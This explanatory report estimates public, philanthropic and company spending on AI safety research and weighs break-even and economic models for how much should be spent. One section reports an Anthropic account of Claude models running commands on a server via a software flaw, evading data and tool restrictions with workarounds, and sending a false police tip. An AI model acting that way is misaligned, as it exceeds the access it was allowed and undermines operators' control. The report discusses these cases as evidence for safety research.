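CAISI's budget pays mainly for testing and standards, not for research into how to build safer systems. The breakdown behind the Institute for Progress's $84 million assigns $24.6 million to developing tests and standards, $13.7 million to monitoring AI progress and running the tests, and $10.2 million to sharing the results and working with industry and other countries. Only $3.5 million is for bringing expertise into government, which includes working with researchers on subjects such as interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model). The remaining $32 million or so covers support staff, overheads, outside contracts and computing.

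The think tank estimated the cost of most of the work from the number of staff needed. It assumed that every employee, from administrator to senior scientist, would cost about $350,000, based on a government salary of $195,200 multiplied by 1.8 to cover benefits and other costs. At that rate, the $52 million for the four lines of work would pay for about 150 people.

Some testing is research. For example, nobody yet has a reliable way to check a model for a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave, so designing such a test requires solving an open scientific problem. Running an existing test on a new model is closer to inspection. CAISI does both, and its budget does not separate spending on the two.

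Parts of the centre's work also have little to do with safety in the usual sense. Even the smaller, $26 million version of CAISI that the Institute for Progress describes would study how foreign countries adopt AI and check models for Chinese propaganda. Counting the whole budget as safety research therefore makes the total somewhat too large.

### Britain and other countries

Britain's AISI has a much larger budget, which the institute has put at £66 million a year, or about $86 million at $1.30 to the pound. That fits the Institute for Progress's description of its $84 million proposal as "on par with peer organizations". AISI tests models before and after release, but it also employs researchers and gives grants, so its budget covers more research than CAISI's.

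The £100 million figure still cited for Britain was the government's initial investment in the taskforce that became AISI in 2023. Treating it as an annual budget would overstate the current budget by half.

In 2024, Canada announced C$50 million over five years for its AI safety institute, an average of C$10 million (about $7.4 million) a year. Comparisons between countries often set the five-year total beside another country's annual budget, which makes Canada's spending look five times as large as it is.

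The European Union pays for AI safety through several channels, including its AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. In 2025 the office offered contracts worth about €9 million for outside help with testing such models for dangerous abilities. The contracts run for several years and don't cover the office's own staff, so they are a small part of what European regulators spend.

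Spending on Japan's AI Safety Institute is also hard to estimate, because the institute is part of a government agency for information technology and works with several ministries. No single budget line would cover its full cost.

CAISI, AISI and the Canadian institute together have about $108 million a year, most of it from Britain, using the $15 million estimate for CAISI. The total covers only these three public bodies. Including the European contracts or Japanese staff would raise it by an amount that is hard to estimate.

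### Research grants

Governments also pay universities to study AI safety. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), the main American funder of basic science outside medicine, set up the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme with the charity Open Philanthropy. They planned to award $20 million over two years, and the NSF announced the first $10.9 million in October 2023. The grants funded research in the strict sense, since they paid scientists to find ways to guarantee that a learning system behaves safely.

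Much of the other AI research that the NSF funds could count as safety research, depending on the definition used. For example, if a university received $600,000 over three years to stop a medical imaging program from failing on scans from unfamiliar machines, a researcher who counts reliability work would include $200,000 a year. A researcher who counts only work on controlling very powerful AI would include nothing.

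The NSF's total budget is falling, which may affect safety grants even if nobody cuts them deliberately. COSSA's *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026), from an association that lobbies for social science, reports that the House bill would give the agency $7.0 billion, about $1.75 billion, or 20%, below the current level. The president had proposed a cut of nearly 55%.

Britain's AISI launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million, in July 2025. Its backers included the Canadian institute, the charity Schmidt Sciences, Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic. A careless count could include the same grants more than once, as British public money, Canadian public money, philanthropy and company spending. Part of the contribution was access to computing power, which the donor may value at list price although providing it costs less.

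Several larger American sums involve AI but are not for safety research. *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs* (MacKenzie) reports that the funding law for fiscal 2026 included $30 million for the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers and students computing power and data for all kinds of AI work. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that the government made this pledge in July 2026 for the use of AI in science. Such funding would cover projects like using AI to discover a new battery material, which would not make AI safer.

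US government funding for AI research outside defence came to roughly $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025, according to CSIS, far below the $16 billion a national commission had recommended for that year. The share that went to safety research is unknown. CSIS names interpretability, cybersecurity and privacy among the subjects that companies have little short-term reason to fund, but it does not say how much each receives.

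The figure also excludes military research, some of which concerns safety. One example is AI Forge, a new programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants Congress to fund more safety research, sees the programme as a sign that the administration takes AI reliability seriously. But the group's article, *Preventing the Next Hugging Face Hack*, gives no budget for AI Forge, so its spending can't be added to the civilian total.

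### Philanthropy

Charities that fund AI safety often publish their grants, usually with the recipient, purpose, date and amount. This makes their spending easier to trace than company spending, though adding the grants up into an annual total takes some care.

Suppose a foundation gives a research group $6 million for three years. The foundation's database may list the whole sum in the first year, so annual spending appears to jump and then fall, even though the group spends $2 million each year. If the group passes $1 million on to smaller projects and publishes those grants too, a total that adds up both sets of grants will count that $1 million twice. Donations from private donors who publish nothing are left out, which makes the total too low.

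Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, has been the largest charitable funder of AI safety research. In February 2025 it invited proposals for technical safety research and said it expected to spend about $40 million on them. That figure covered one planned round of grants, some lasting more than a year, and was not the charity's annual budget for AI safety or the total for all donors.

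Americans for Responsible Innovation describes philanthropic funding as limited in size and scope to argue for public money. Still, $40 million from the field's leading donor suggests that charities alone are not spending billions of dollars a year on technical research.

### What AI companies spend on safety

The safety work inside AI companies is probably larger than all the public programmes, but its cost is the hardest to find. Companies publish long documents about the tests they run on new models but rarely include the cost. Their accounts normally report research and development as one sum. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety plans, but not their safety budgets.

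In July 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a new team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The pledge was for a share of computing power rather than a sum of money. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after its leaders left. Fortune later reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the promised share, so counting the pledge as spending would apparently have overstated the resources the team received.

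Outsiders therefore estimate company spending by counting staff. They look for people whose job titles, publications or online profiles suggest that they work on safety, then multiply the number by an assumed cost per person:

Safety spending = number of safety staff × average cost of each

Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026) suggested in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, based on a rough staffing estimate, that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. A large airliner carries about 300 passengers, and 300 people would cost $105 million a year at the $350,000 per person that the Institute for Progress assumed for government employees.

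Leading AI companies pay much more than the government, and their researchers use expensive computers. At an illustrative $1.5 million per person per year, the same 300 people would cost $450 million. The headcount is also uncertain, because job titles don't reliably show who works on safety. An engineer with an ordinary title may spend two days a week making a model harder to trick, and someone on a "safety" team may spend most of the week on customer complaints.

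The biggest weakness of estimating spending from headcount is that it measures computing costs poorly. A team of ten that trains its own experimental models can use more computing power than a team of fifty, so headcount would rank the two in the wrong order. The method will also miss more of the cost as companies give more research tasks to AI agents. It can reasonably distinguish $100 million from $10 billion, but it isn't precise enough to show whether a company's safety spending rose by 20% last year.

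Companies also have more reason to fund some kinds of safety work than others. The Federation of American Scientists' policy proposal *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* argues that companies will fix visible problems that drive customers away, such as a chatbot that gives bad service, but will spend too little on basic research into why models develop unexpected abilities and on failures that arise when many agents interact. This seems right in general, although some AI companies publish basic safety research that brings in no obvious revenue.

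### How the definition changes the total

Even a company willing to publish its safety budget would first have to decide what to count as safety. The narrowest common definition includes only research on alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend, and the interpretability work that helps developers check whether it does. A broader definition adds robustness, which means making systems withstand manipulation and unfamiliar situations. A still broader one adds security, which includes protecting a model from theft.

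Training from human feedback is the most disputed item. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce more of the kind those people prefer. This can teach the model to refuse to help with fraud, but it also teaches the model to write clear emails and follow instructions, which is a large part of what customers pay for.

The table uses an invented company to show how each addition changes the total.

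| Definition of safety research | Cost added | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and interpretability only | $100 million | $100 million |
| Adding robustness | $60 million | $160 million |
| Adding security | $240 million | $400 million |
| Adding training from human feedback | $800 million | $1.2 billion |

A critic could report that this company spends $100 million on safety and its press office could report $1.2 billion, and both would be accurate under different definitions. The wide definition has some merit because people who rely on a model care whether it behaves well, not which team made it do so. But it counts a good deal of ordinary product development, so the company could raise its reported safety spending just by making its chatbot more pleasant to use. A fair compromise would be to count only the part of human feedback training that aims to prevent harm, if the company could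 separate it.

Advocates of public funding also define safety research in different ways. Americans for Responsible Innovation uses the term "AI assurance" for finding and managing the risks of AI systems, and lists interpretability, robustness and alignment as the research behind it. The Federation of American Scientists also includes securing chips and data centres, and studying how agents behave in groups. The chip-security grants in the House appropriations report count as safety research under the Federation's definition, but not under one limited to how models behave.

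Estimates of American public spending on AI safety research also depend on what is counted. The narrowest available figure is the appropriation for CAISI, up to $10 million in fiscal 2026. All of NIST's work on AI research and measurement, including CAISI's share, comes to at least $55 million. All government AI research outside defence comes to about $3.3 billion for fiscal 2025. The first figure leaves out safety research at universities and other agencies, while the last includes work on making AI more capable and on using it in other fields. The amount spent on safety research lies between them, and finding it would require checking each grant.

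Companies that only use AI, such as those in the Infosys survey, also have responsible AI budgets. That money pays for using existing systems carefully rather than for research on making AI safer, so it does not belong in a total for AI safety research.

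## What the comparison between losses and safety spending can show

People who argue about AI budgets often cite the ratio of spending on powerful AI to spending on safety. One well-known figure is 10,000 to 1, usually attributed to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a leading AI textbook. It compares more than $100 billion for building general AI (AI that could do most of what people can) with about $10 million of public money for safety research.

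### Where 10,000 to 1 comes from

The $100 billion is private spending worldwide, while the $10 million matches the appropriation of a single American agency, CAISI. *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter*, an open letter by Lee, also gives $10 million as the agency's budget, and Russell's figure may come from that budget too. If so, the ratio leaves out Britain's AISI, whose budget is more than eight times as large, as well as university grants, charities and the safety teams inside AI companies.

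The larger number is also uncertain. *Human Compatible AI and AGI Risks* (2025), an unsigned summary of a podcast with Russell, puts it at potentially $500 billion for 2024 alone, which would make the ratio 50,000 to 1. That seems too high for money actually spent, since the combined capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta was $410 billion in 2025.

The table recalculates the ratio with sums that are closer in scope.

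| What is compared | Spending on AI | Spending on safety | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The usual claim | $100 billion, private, worldwide | $10 million, one American agency | 10,000 to 1 |
| The same spending and safety funding worldwide | $100 billion | $100 million to $200 million | 500 to 1,000 to 1 |
| Four companies' capital spending and a wider safety total | $410 billion | About $600 million | About 700 to 1 |
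| US government AI research outside defence and CAISI | $3.3 billion | $10 million | 330 to 1 |
| The same research and the part of it that concerns safety | $3.3 billion | $264 million | 12.5 to 1 |

The worldwide safety figure of $100 million to $200 million comes from Lee and probably leaves out most of the work inside companies. The $600 million figure combines the three public institutes' $108 million, Open Philanthropy's planned $40 million round and an illustrative $450 million for 300 company staff.

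The $3.3 billion figure for American public AI research comes from CSIS. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* estimates that robustness received about 6% of the National Science Foundation's AI funding each year and interpretability about 2%. Applying both shares to the full $3.3 billion gives $264 million, though other agencies may spend a smaller share on these subjects. Counting only interpretability gives $66 million, a ratio of 50 to 1 between total research funding and interpretability funding.

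Publication counts give a similar result. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites an estimate that 1% to 3% of AI publications, or one in every 33 to 100, are about safety. Comparing safety research with AI research seems fairer than comparing it with all AI spending, which includes data centres that cost far more than researchers and also serve paying customers. On that basis, the ratio of AI research to safety research is mostly in the tens, so safety is still a small part of the field.

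No ratio shows how much safety research there ought to be. If brakes made up 2% of the cost of a car, the 50-to-1 ratio would not prove that the manufacturer had spent too little on them. Lee's letter has the same weakness when it compares an American military budget of $800 billion with $0.1 billion for AI safety. The military pays for soldiers, ships and pensions, so the 8,000-to-1 ratio is weak evidence of whether the next dollar would do more good in AI safety research.

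### From large losses to larger budgets

Loss figures seem to offer a better argument for more safety spending, because they measure harm instead of another industry's spending. On the middle estimate, AI caused about $6.7 billion of losses worldwide in 2025, or 62 times the combined budgets of the three public institutes. The institutes would cover their cost if their work prevented 1.6% of such losses each year. Advocates can reasonably say that this is a low threshold and that governments should therefore spend more.

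The last step is weak because a budget can repay its cost many times over even when increasing it would achieve nothing. The decision to spend more should depend on how much loss each additional dollar would prevent. Suppose the first $100 million of research would prevent $400 million of losses a year, the second $100 million would prevent $120 million, and the third would prevent only $40 million. A government should then stop at $200 million, even though more than $6 billion of losses would remain.

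Low losses, on the other hand, can make successful research look like a waste of money. If research made AI agents so reliable that they hardly ever damaged a customer's data, the recorded losses would be tiny.

Many of the reported losses can also be reduced by measures other than safety research. Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the FBI's figure for AI-related losses. A bank can delay a large first payment to a cryptocurrency exchange, and a social network can remove advertisements for fake trading sites. Both measures work whether a person or a chatbot wrote the scammer's messages. Research on training models to refuse to help criminals would prevent some fraud, but a gang can switch to a model without those safeguards.

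Companies' losses are also mixed, since EY counted breaches of AI rules and high energy use as well as biased outputs. If safety research could affect only a fifth of the $6.7 billion, a share chosen for illustration, the three institutes would have to prevent 8% of that fifth instead of 1.6% of the total. That is still possible, but it is much less clear that it would be easy.

### Failures that cost almost nothing

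Loss totals also leave out the dangers that worry many safety researchers most. A system that escaped its developers' control might do enormous damage, but no such disaster has happened.

Less serious failures of control have happened, and they often cost outsiders almost nothing. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which its Claude models took actions they should not have taken on real websites. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

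Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". Fortune reported that in one of them, a model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, which marked it as spam. A database of losses would record almost no loss for these events. They are still useful evidence for safety researchers, because a model that works around a restriction in a harmless setting might do the same with a payment system or a power grid.

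Anthropic also responded to the failures by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which presumably made some tests less realistic. Nobody has estimated the monetary value of that harm. The company chose what to investigate and publish, so outsiders can't use the report to calculate how often such failures occur.

*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes estimating the cost of severe AI risks before they happen. The US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Carpenter wants it to run the same exercise for AI. This could produce useful estimates of severity. For example, an engineer can work out what a week without electricity would cost a city, but the probability that an AI system causes the blackout would still be a matter of judgement.

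### How much a programme must prevent

Break-even analysis deals with that uncertainty by turning the question around. It leaves open how much loss a programme will prevent and works out how much it would have to prevent:

Reduction needed = annual cost of the programme ÷ expected annual loss without it

RAND has used this approach more than once. Jackson and Frelinger (2025), in *Valuing and Assessing Prevention and Preparedness for Potential Artificial Intelligence Disasters*, asked what must be true for measures against AI risks to justify their cost. According to Society Speaks' *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering in betrouwbaarheid* (2026), a public discussion page about a 2026 RAND study, that study applied break-even analysis to a major national investment in research on trustworthy AI and tested plausible assumptions about risks, benefits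 and costs.

For example, a $10 billion national programme spread evenly over ten years would cost $1 billion a year. The table gives the reduction in losses it would need under different assumptions. These calculations illustrate the method and are not RAND's results.

| Expected annual loss | Basis | Reduction needed |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | Bottom of the 2025 range | 100% |
| $1.8 billion | American share of the middle estimate, by size of economy | 56% |
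| $6.7 billion | Middle estimate, worldwide | 15% |
| $16.7 billion | Middle estimate plus a 1% yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster | 6% |
| $50 billion | Top of the 2025 range | 2% |

The reduction needed depends heavily on whose losses are counted. A government that counts only American losses would need the programme to prevent more than half of them, while one that counts losses worldwide would need it to prevent 15%. The possible disaster matters even more. At a yearly probability of 1%, it adds $10 billion to the expected loss. Lowering that probability to 0.1% cuts the addition to $1 billion and raises the reduction needed to 13%.

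Another way to judge the research programme is to compare its cost with that of a single large failure. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, gives the global cost as about $13 billion. The fault did not involve AI, but an AI failure could spread through shared software in a similar way. The programme would break even if it prevented one failure of that size every 13 years.

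The formula treats the savings as starting immediately. If the research took five years to produce anything useful, and the savings stopped when the programme ended, the required reduction in the remaining years would double from 15% to 30% on the middle estimate. Research results often stay useful long after a programme ends, which would lower the required reduction. Break-even analysis can identify the number that a sceptic and an advocate disagree about, but it can't show whether a reduction of 15% or 30% is achievable.

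### The 37% limit for companies

Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, two accounting professors, built a model that goes further and finds the best amount to spend. In *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002), they showed that, under certain conditions, a company should spend no more than 1/e, or about 37%, of its expected loss from a security breach on preventing it. (The number e is about 2.718.)

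The limit is easiest to see when each extra dollar cuts the remaining loss by a constant percentage. Let *m* be the expected loss, in dollars, that the first dollar of security prevents. As the company spends more, the remaining loss shrinks, and each new dollar prevents less. The company should stop when a dollar of spending prevents exactly one dollar of loss. At that point the remaining loss is 1/*m* of the original, and the company has spent this share of the original expected loss:

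Best share to spend = ln(*m*) ÷ *m*

| Loss prevented by the first dollar | Best spending, as a share of expected loss | Share of the loss that remains |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0% | 100% |
| $2 | 35% | 50% |
| $2.72 | 37% | 37% |
| $10 | 23% | 10% |
| $100 | 5% | 1% |

The share never rises above 37%. It is low when security measures work badly, because spending on them is hardly worthwhile, and also when they work very well, because a little spending is enough. So even a single company can't work out the right budget from the size of a loss alone.

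The model also helps explain why companies in the Infosys survey could sensibly spend three times as much on responsible AI as they lost to incidents, because those losses are what remained after the spending. If the companies spent the best amount, the three-to-one ratio would mean that the first dollar prevented about $20 of losses and that total spending was only about 15% of what they would have lost without it.

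Gordon and Loeb assumed a company that knows its expected loss, cares only about the average outcome and could survive the breach. They proved the 37% limit for two families of curves linking spending to the chance of a breach. In 2006 Jan Willemson, a computer scientist, constructed a curve that met their general assumptions but for which the best level of spending could reach 50% of the expected loss. With slightly weaker assumptions, the share could come close to 100%.

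Public safety research fits these conditions badly. Nobody knows the expected loss, the worst outcomes might not be survivable, and one discovery could protect thousands of companies for decades. Applying 37% to the range for 2025 would give a limit between $0.4 billion and $18 billion a year, but this limit would have to cover all protection against AI losses, including banks' fraud controls, and would not account for disasters that have not happened yet.

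A company also has little reason to count the benefits to others. Suppose a safety technique costs $10 million to develop and would save its developer $4 million and everyone else $30 million. The developer won't pay for it, even though the total savings are more than three times the cost. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that such spillovers, together with high upfront costs, probably leave exploratory safety research underfunded, and that public grants remain essential. It adds that much safety research makes only small improvements to established techniques, and that the argument applies less well to this work.

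Public grants might replace money that companies would have spent anyway. Americans for Responsible Innovation counters with the example of the National Institutes of Health, the US medical research funder, whose spending increased biotechnology innovation without displacing private investment. The example is encouraging, but drug companies can patent discoveries that build on public research. A company that makes its model safer may have less to sell as a result of that work, so the public share of AI safety research may have to be larger.

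### Jones's estimate of 1% of GDP or more

The most ambitious model starts from the value of human life instead of past losses. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, considers a one-time risk that AI kills everyone, which spending over the preceding years can reduce. In its simplest form, the best share of income to spend, *s*, satisfies:

*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

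Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. American agencies value a life at around $10 million, about 180 times annual consumption per person. If the risk is 1% and effectiveness is 0.01, multiplying the two by 180 gives 1.8%, which would imply that society should spend a little under 2% of its income.

In Jones's full model, spending becomes less effective as it rises. The main assumptions are that the risk over ten years is 1%, that spending could remove half of that risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. The table shows the model's recommended spending when one assumption changes.

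| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| Main assumptions | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Spending can remove a fifth of the risk instead of half | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates a fifth of the removable risk instead of half | 7.2% |
| Some value placed on future generations | 29.5% |

If the risk is 0.1%, or spending is one-fifth as effective as in the main case, the best amount to spend is zero. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn from wide ranges, such as a risk between 0% and 2%. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the simulations, zero in 33%, and in between in fewer than 2%.

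Gilson (2026), an article for Stanford's business school, puts 1% of American GDP at more than $310 billion a year. Jones told Gilson that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a forum post written with AI help, uses the model to argue that budgets are too small by three orders of magnitude (OOMs), a factor of 1,000. It converts 1% to 8% of GDP into $290 billion to $1.5 trillion, but on the same GDP figure 8% would be about $2.3 trillion.

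Recommendations this large are hard to reconcile with the $10 million value Jones places on a life. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per American, at $85,000 of GDP per person. It lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, a reduction worth about $33,000 per person. The programme therefore costs about four times as much as the risk reduction is worth. The equations seem to include the cost of only one year of spending but the benefit of all ten.

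Even spending 1% of GDP would fail this test under the main assumptions, because it would cost $8,500 per person over the decade for a benefit worth about $3,300. It would pass if the risk were above roughly 2.5%, or if people gave future generations the modest weight that Jones uses in one version. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of the risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Those estimates were not limited to the next decade, but they show that many experts would put the risk high enough to justify the spending.

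There is even less evidence about how effective the spending would be. No experiment shows what share of the risk a year's GDP would remove, and a government could not spend that much on research. Jones supports the case for large spending by pointing out that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3%, but he acknowledges that there is little sense that 4% was the right amount. The pandemic comparison shows that societies will pay heavily to avoid deaths, but it is not evidence that spending on AI safety would prevent them.

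Growiec and Prettner reach a similar conclusion with a different model. They find that even if the probability of catastrophe is around 1%, the bottom of the range of AI experts' estimates, society should be willing to pay at least 10% of its consumption each year to avoid it. They call the current underinvestment "colossal". But their figure is what it would be worth paying to avoid the catastrophe, and a government can't simply buy that outcome. A research programme that cost 10% of consumption and removed only a small part of the risk wouldn't be worth the money.

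### Losses set against AI's benefits

Spending on safety can also pay for itself by preserving more of the gains from AI. In a July 2026 RAND paper, Jackson describes four hypothetical futures in which AI brings large benefits but causes different amounts of damage. In the mildest, small accidents barely reduce the gains. In the second, frequent or larger accidents cancel out most of them. In the third, the damage slightly exceeds the benefits, and in the worst it far exceeds them, although humanity survives.

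Jackson's main result is that a country that adopts advanced AI later than another, but has 5% lower costs from accidents and misuse, eventually overtakes the earlier adopter in both of the middle futures.

A small cost advantage matters so much because the net benefit is the difference between two large numbers. Suppose AI brings a country $100 billion a year in benefits and $95 billion in costs, for a net benefit of $5 billion. Cutting the costs by 5% saves $4.75 billion and nearly doubles the net benefit. If the costs were $105 billion instead, a 5% cut would turn a $5 billion annual loss into a gain of $250 million.

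The four futures are hypothetical, and Jackson does not estimate their dollar costs or probabilities. He considers the mildest the likely best case, because incidents so far have cost relatively little and have mostly affected those who caused them. That description fits a company whose AI agent deletes its own files, but not the fraud victims in the FBI's figures. Many of the measures in Jackson's paper concern resilience, such as stopping a failure from spreading and recovering quickly, and would draw on some of the same money as safety research.

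### Objections to spending more

Critics of larger safety budgets can point to better uses for the money. Under Jones's main assumptions, spending 1% of GDP on safety for ten years would cost about $25 million per expected death avoided, which is two and a half times the value American agencies usually place on a life. Some global health programmes save a life for several thousand dollars.

That objection is strong against spending $310 billion a year on today's evidence, but much weaker against raising CAISI's budget from $10 million to the $84 million that the Institute for Progress proposes. The first serious tests of a new technology may well achieve far more per dollar than a giant programme does on average. Jones's curve mostly rules this out, because it makes the first dollar only slightly more effective than the last dollar of a 1% programme. Global health programmes couldn't keep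 saving lives at their current cost per life with unlimited money either, and a complete comparison would also have to value the future generations that extinction would prevent.

A shortage of researchers could also limit how much safety research extra funding produces. At $1.5 million per person, including computing, $310 billion would pay for more than 200,000 people, while a rough estimate puts the safety staff at leading companies at 300. If a government doubled its grants and the number of qualified people stayed the same, much of the extra money would go into higher salaries.

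However, the number of researchers can grow when funders give them a few years' notice. *Trust Issues* found that research on protecting privacy in machine learning rose from 0.1% to about 5% of the funding it analysed. Some of the researchers who did this work probably moved from neighbouring fields, and others could move into safety the same way. The shortage is therefore a good reason to increase budgets gradually. It hardly justifies keeping CAISI at its present size, because $84 million would pay for only about 150 people and their outside costs.

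The hardest objection to answer is that safety research can make AI more powerful. A technique that makes an agent follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful, so a company may then give it more demanding and dangerous work. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that safety research is hard to distinguish from capability research. This is a problem for proposals to reserve a fixed share of spending for safety, because a company could meet the target partly by relabelling its existing work. Bengio and colleagues made such a proposal in 2024, calling for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

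Gan models an AI company that divides its computing power between customers, capability research and safety research, starting with 5% for safety. In one scenario, moving computing power from customers to safety, mostly early on, lowers the probability of a catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the starting probability is 25%, it falls to 14%. These results come from assumed risks and an assumed return on safety research. Gan's earlier paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), describes the productivity of safety research as unknown.

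In the model, a company loses little by committing to a constant safety share before learning how well the research works, as long as safety work does not also advance capability. If it does, the company can't tell in advance what the commitment will cost. A public funder can partly avoid the problem by choosing projects with little commercial value, such as finding hidden backdoors or checking companies' own safety tests. Companies already have good reasons to pay for work that makes their products both safer and more capable, so public money would probably add less there.
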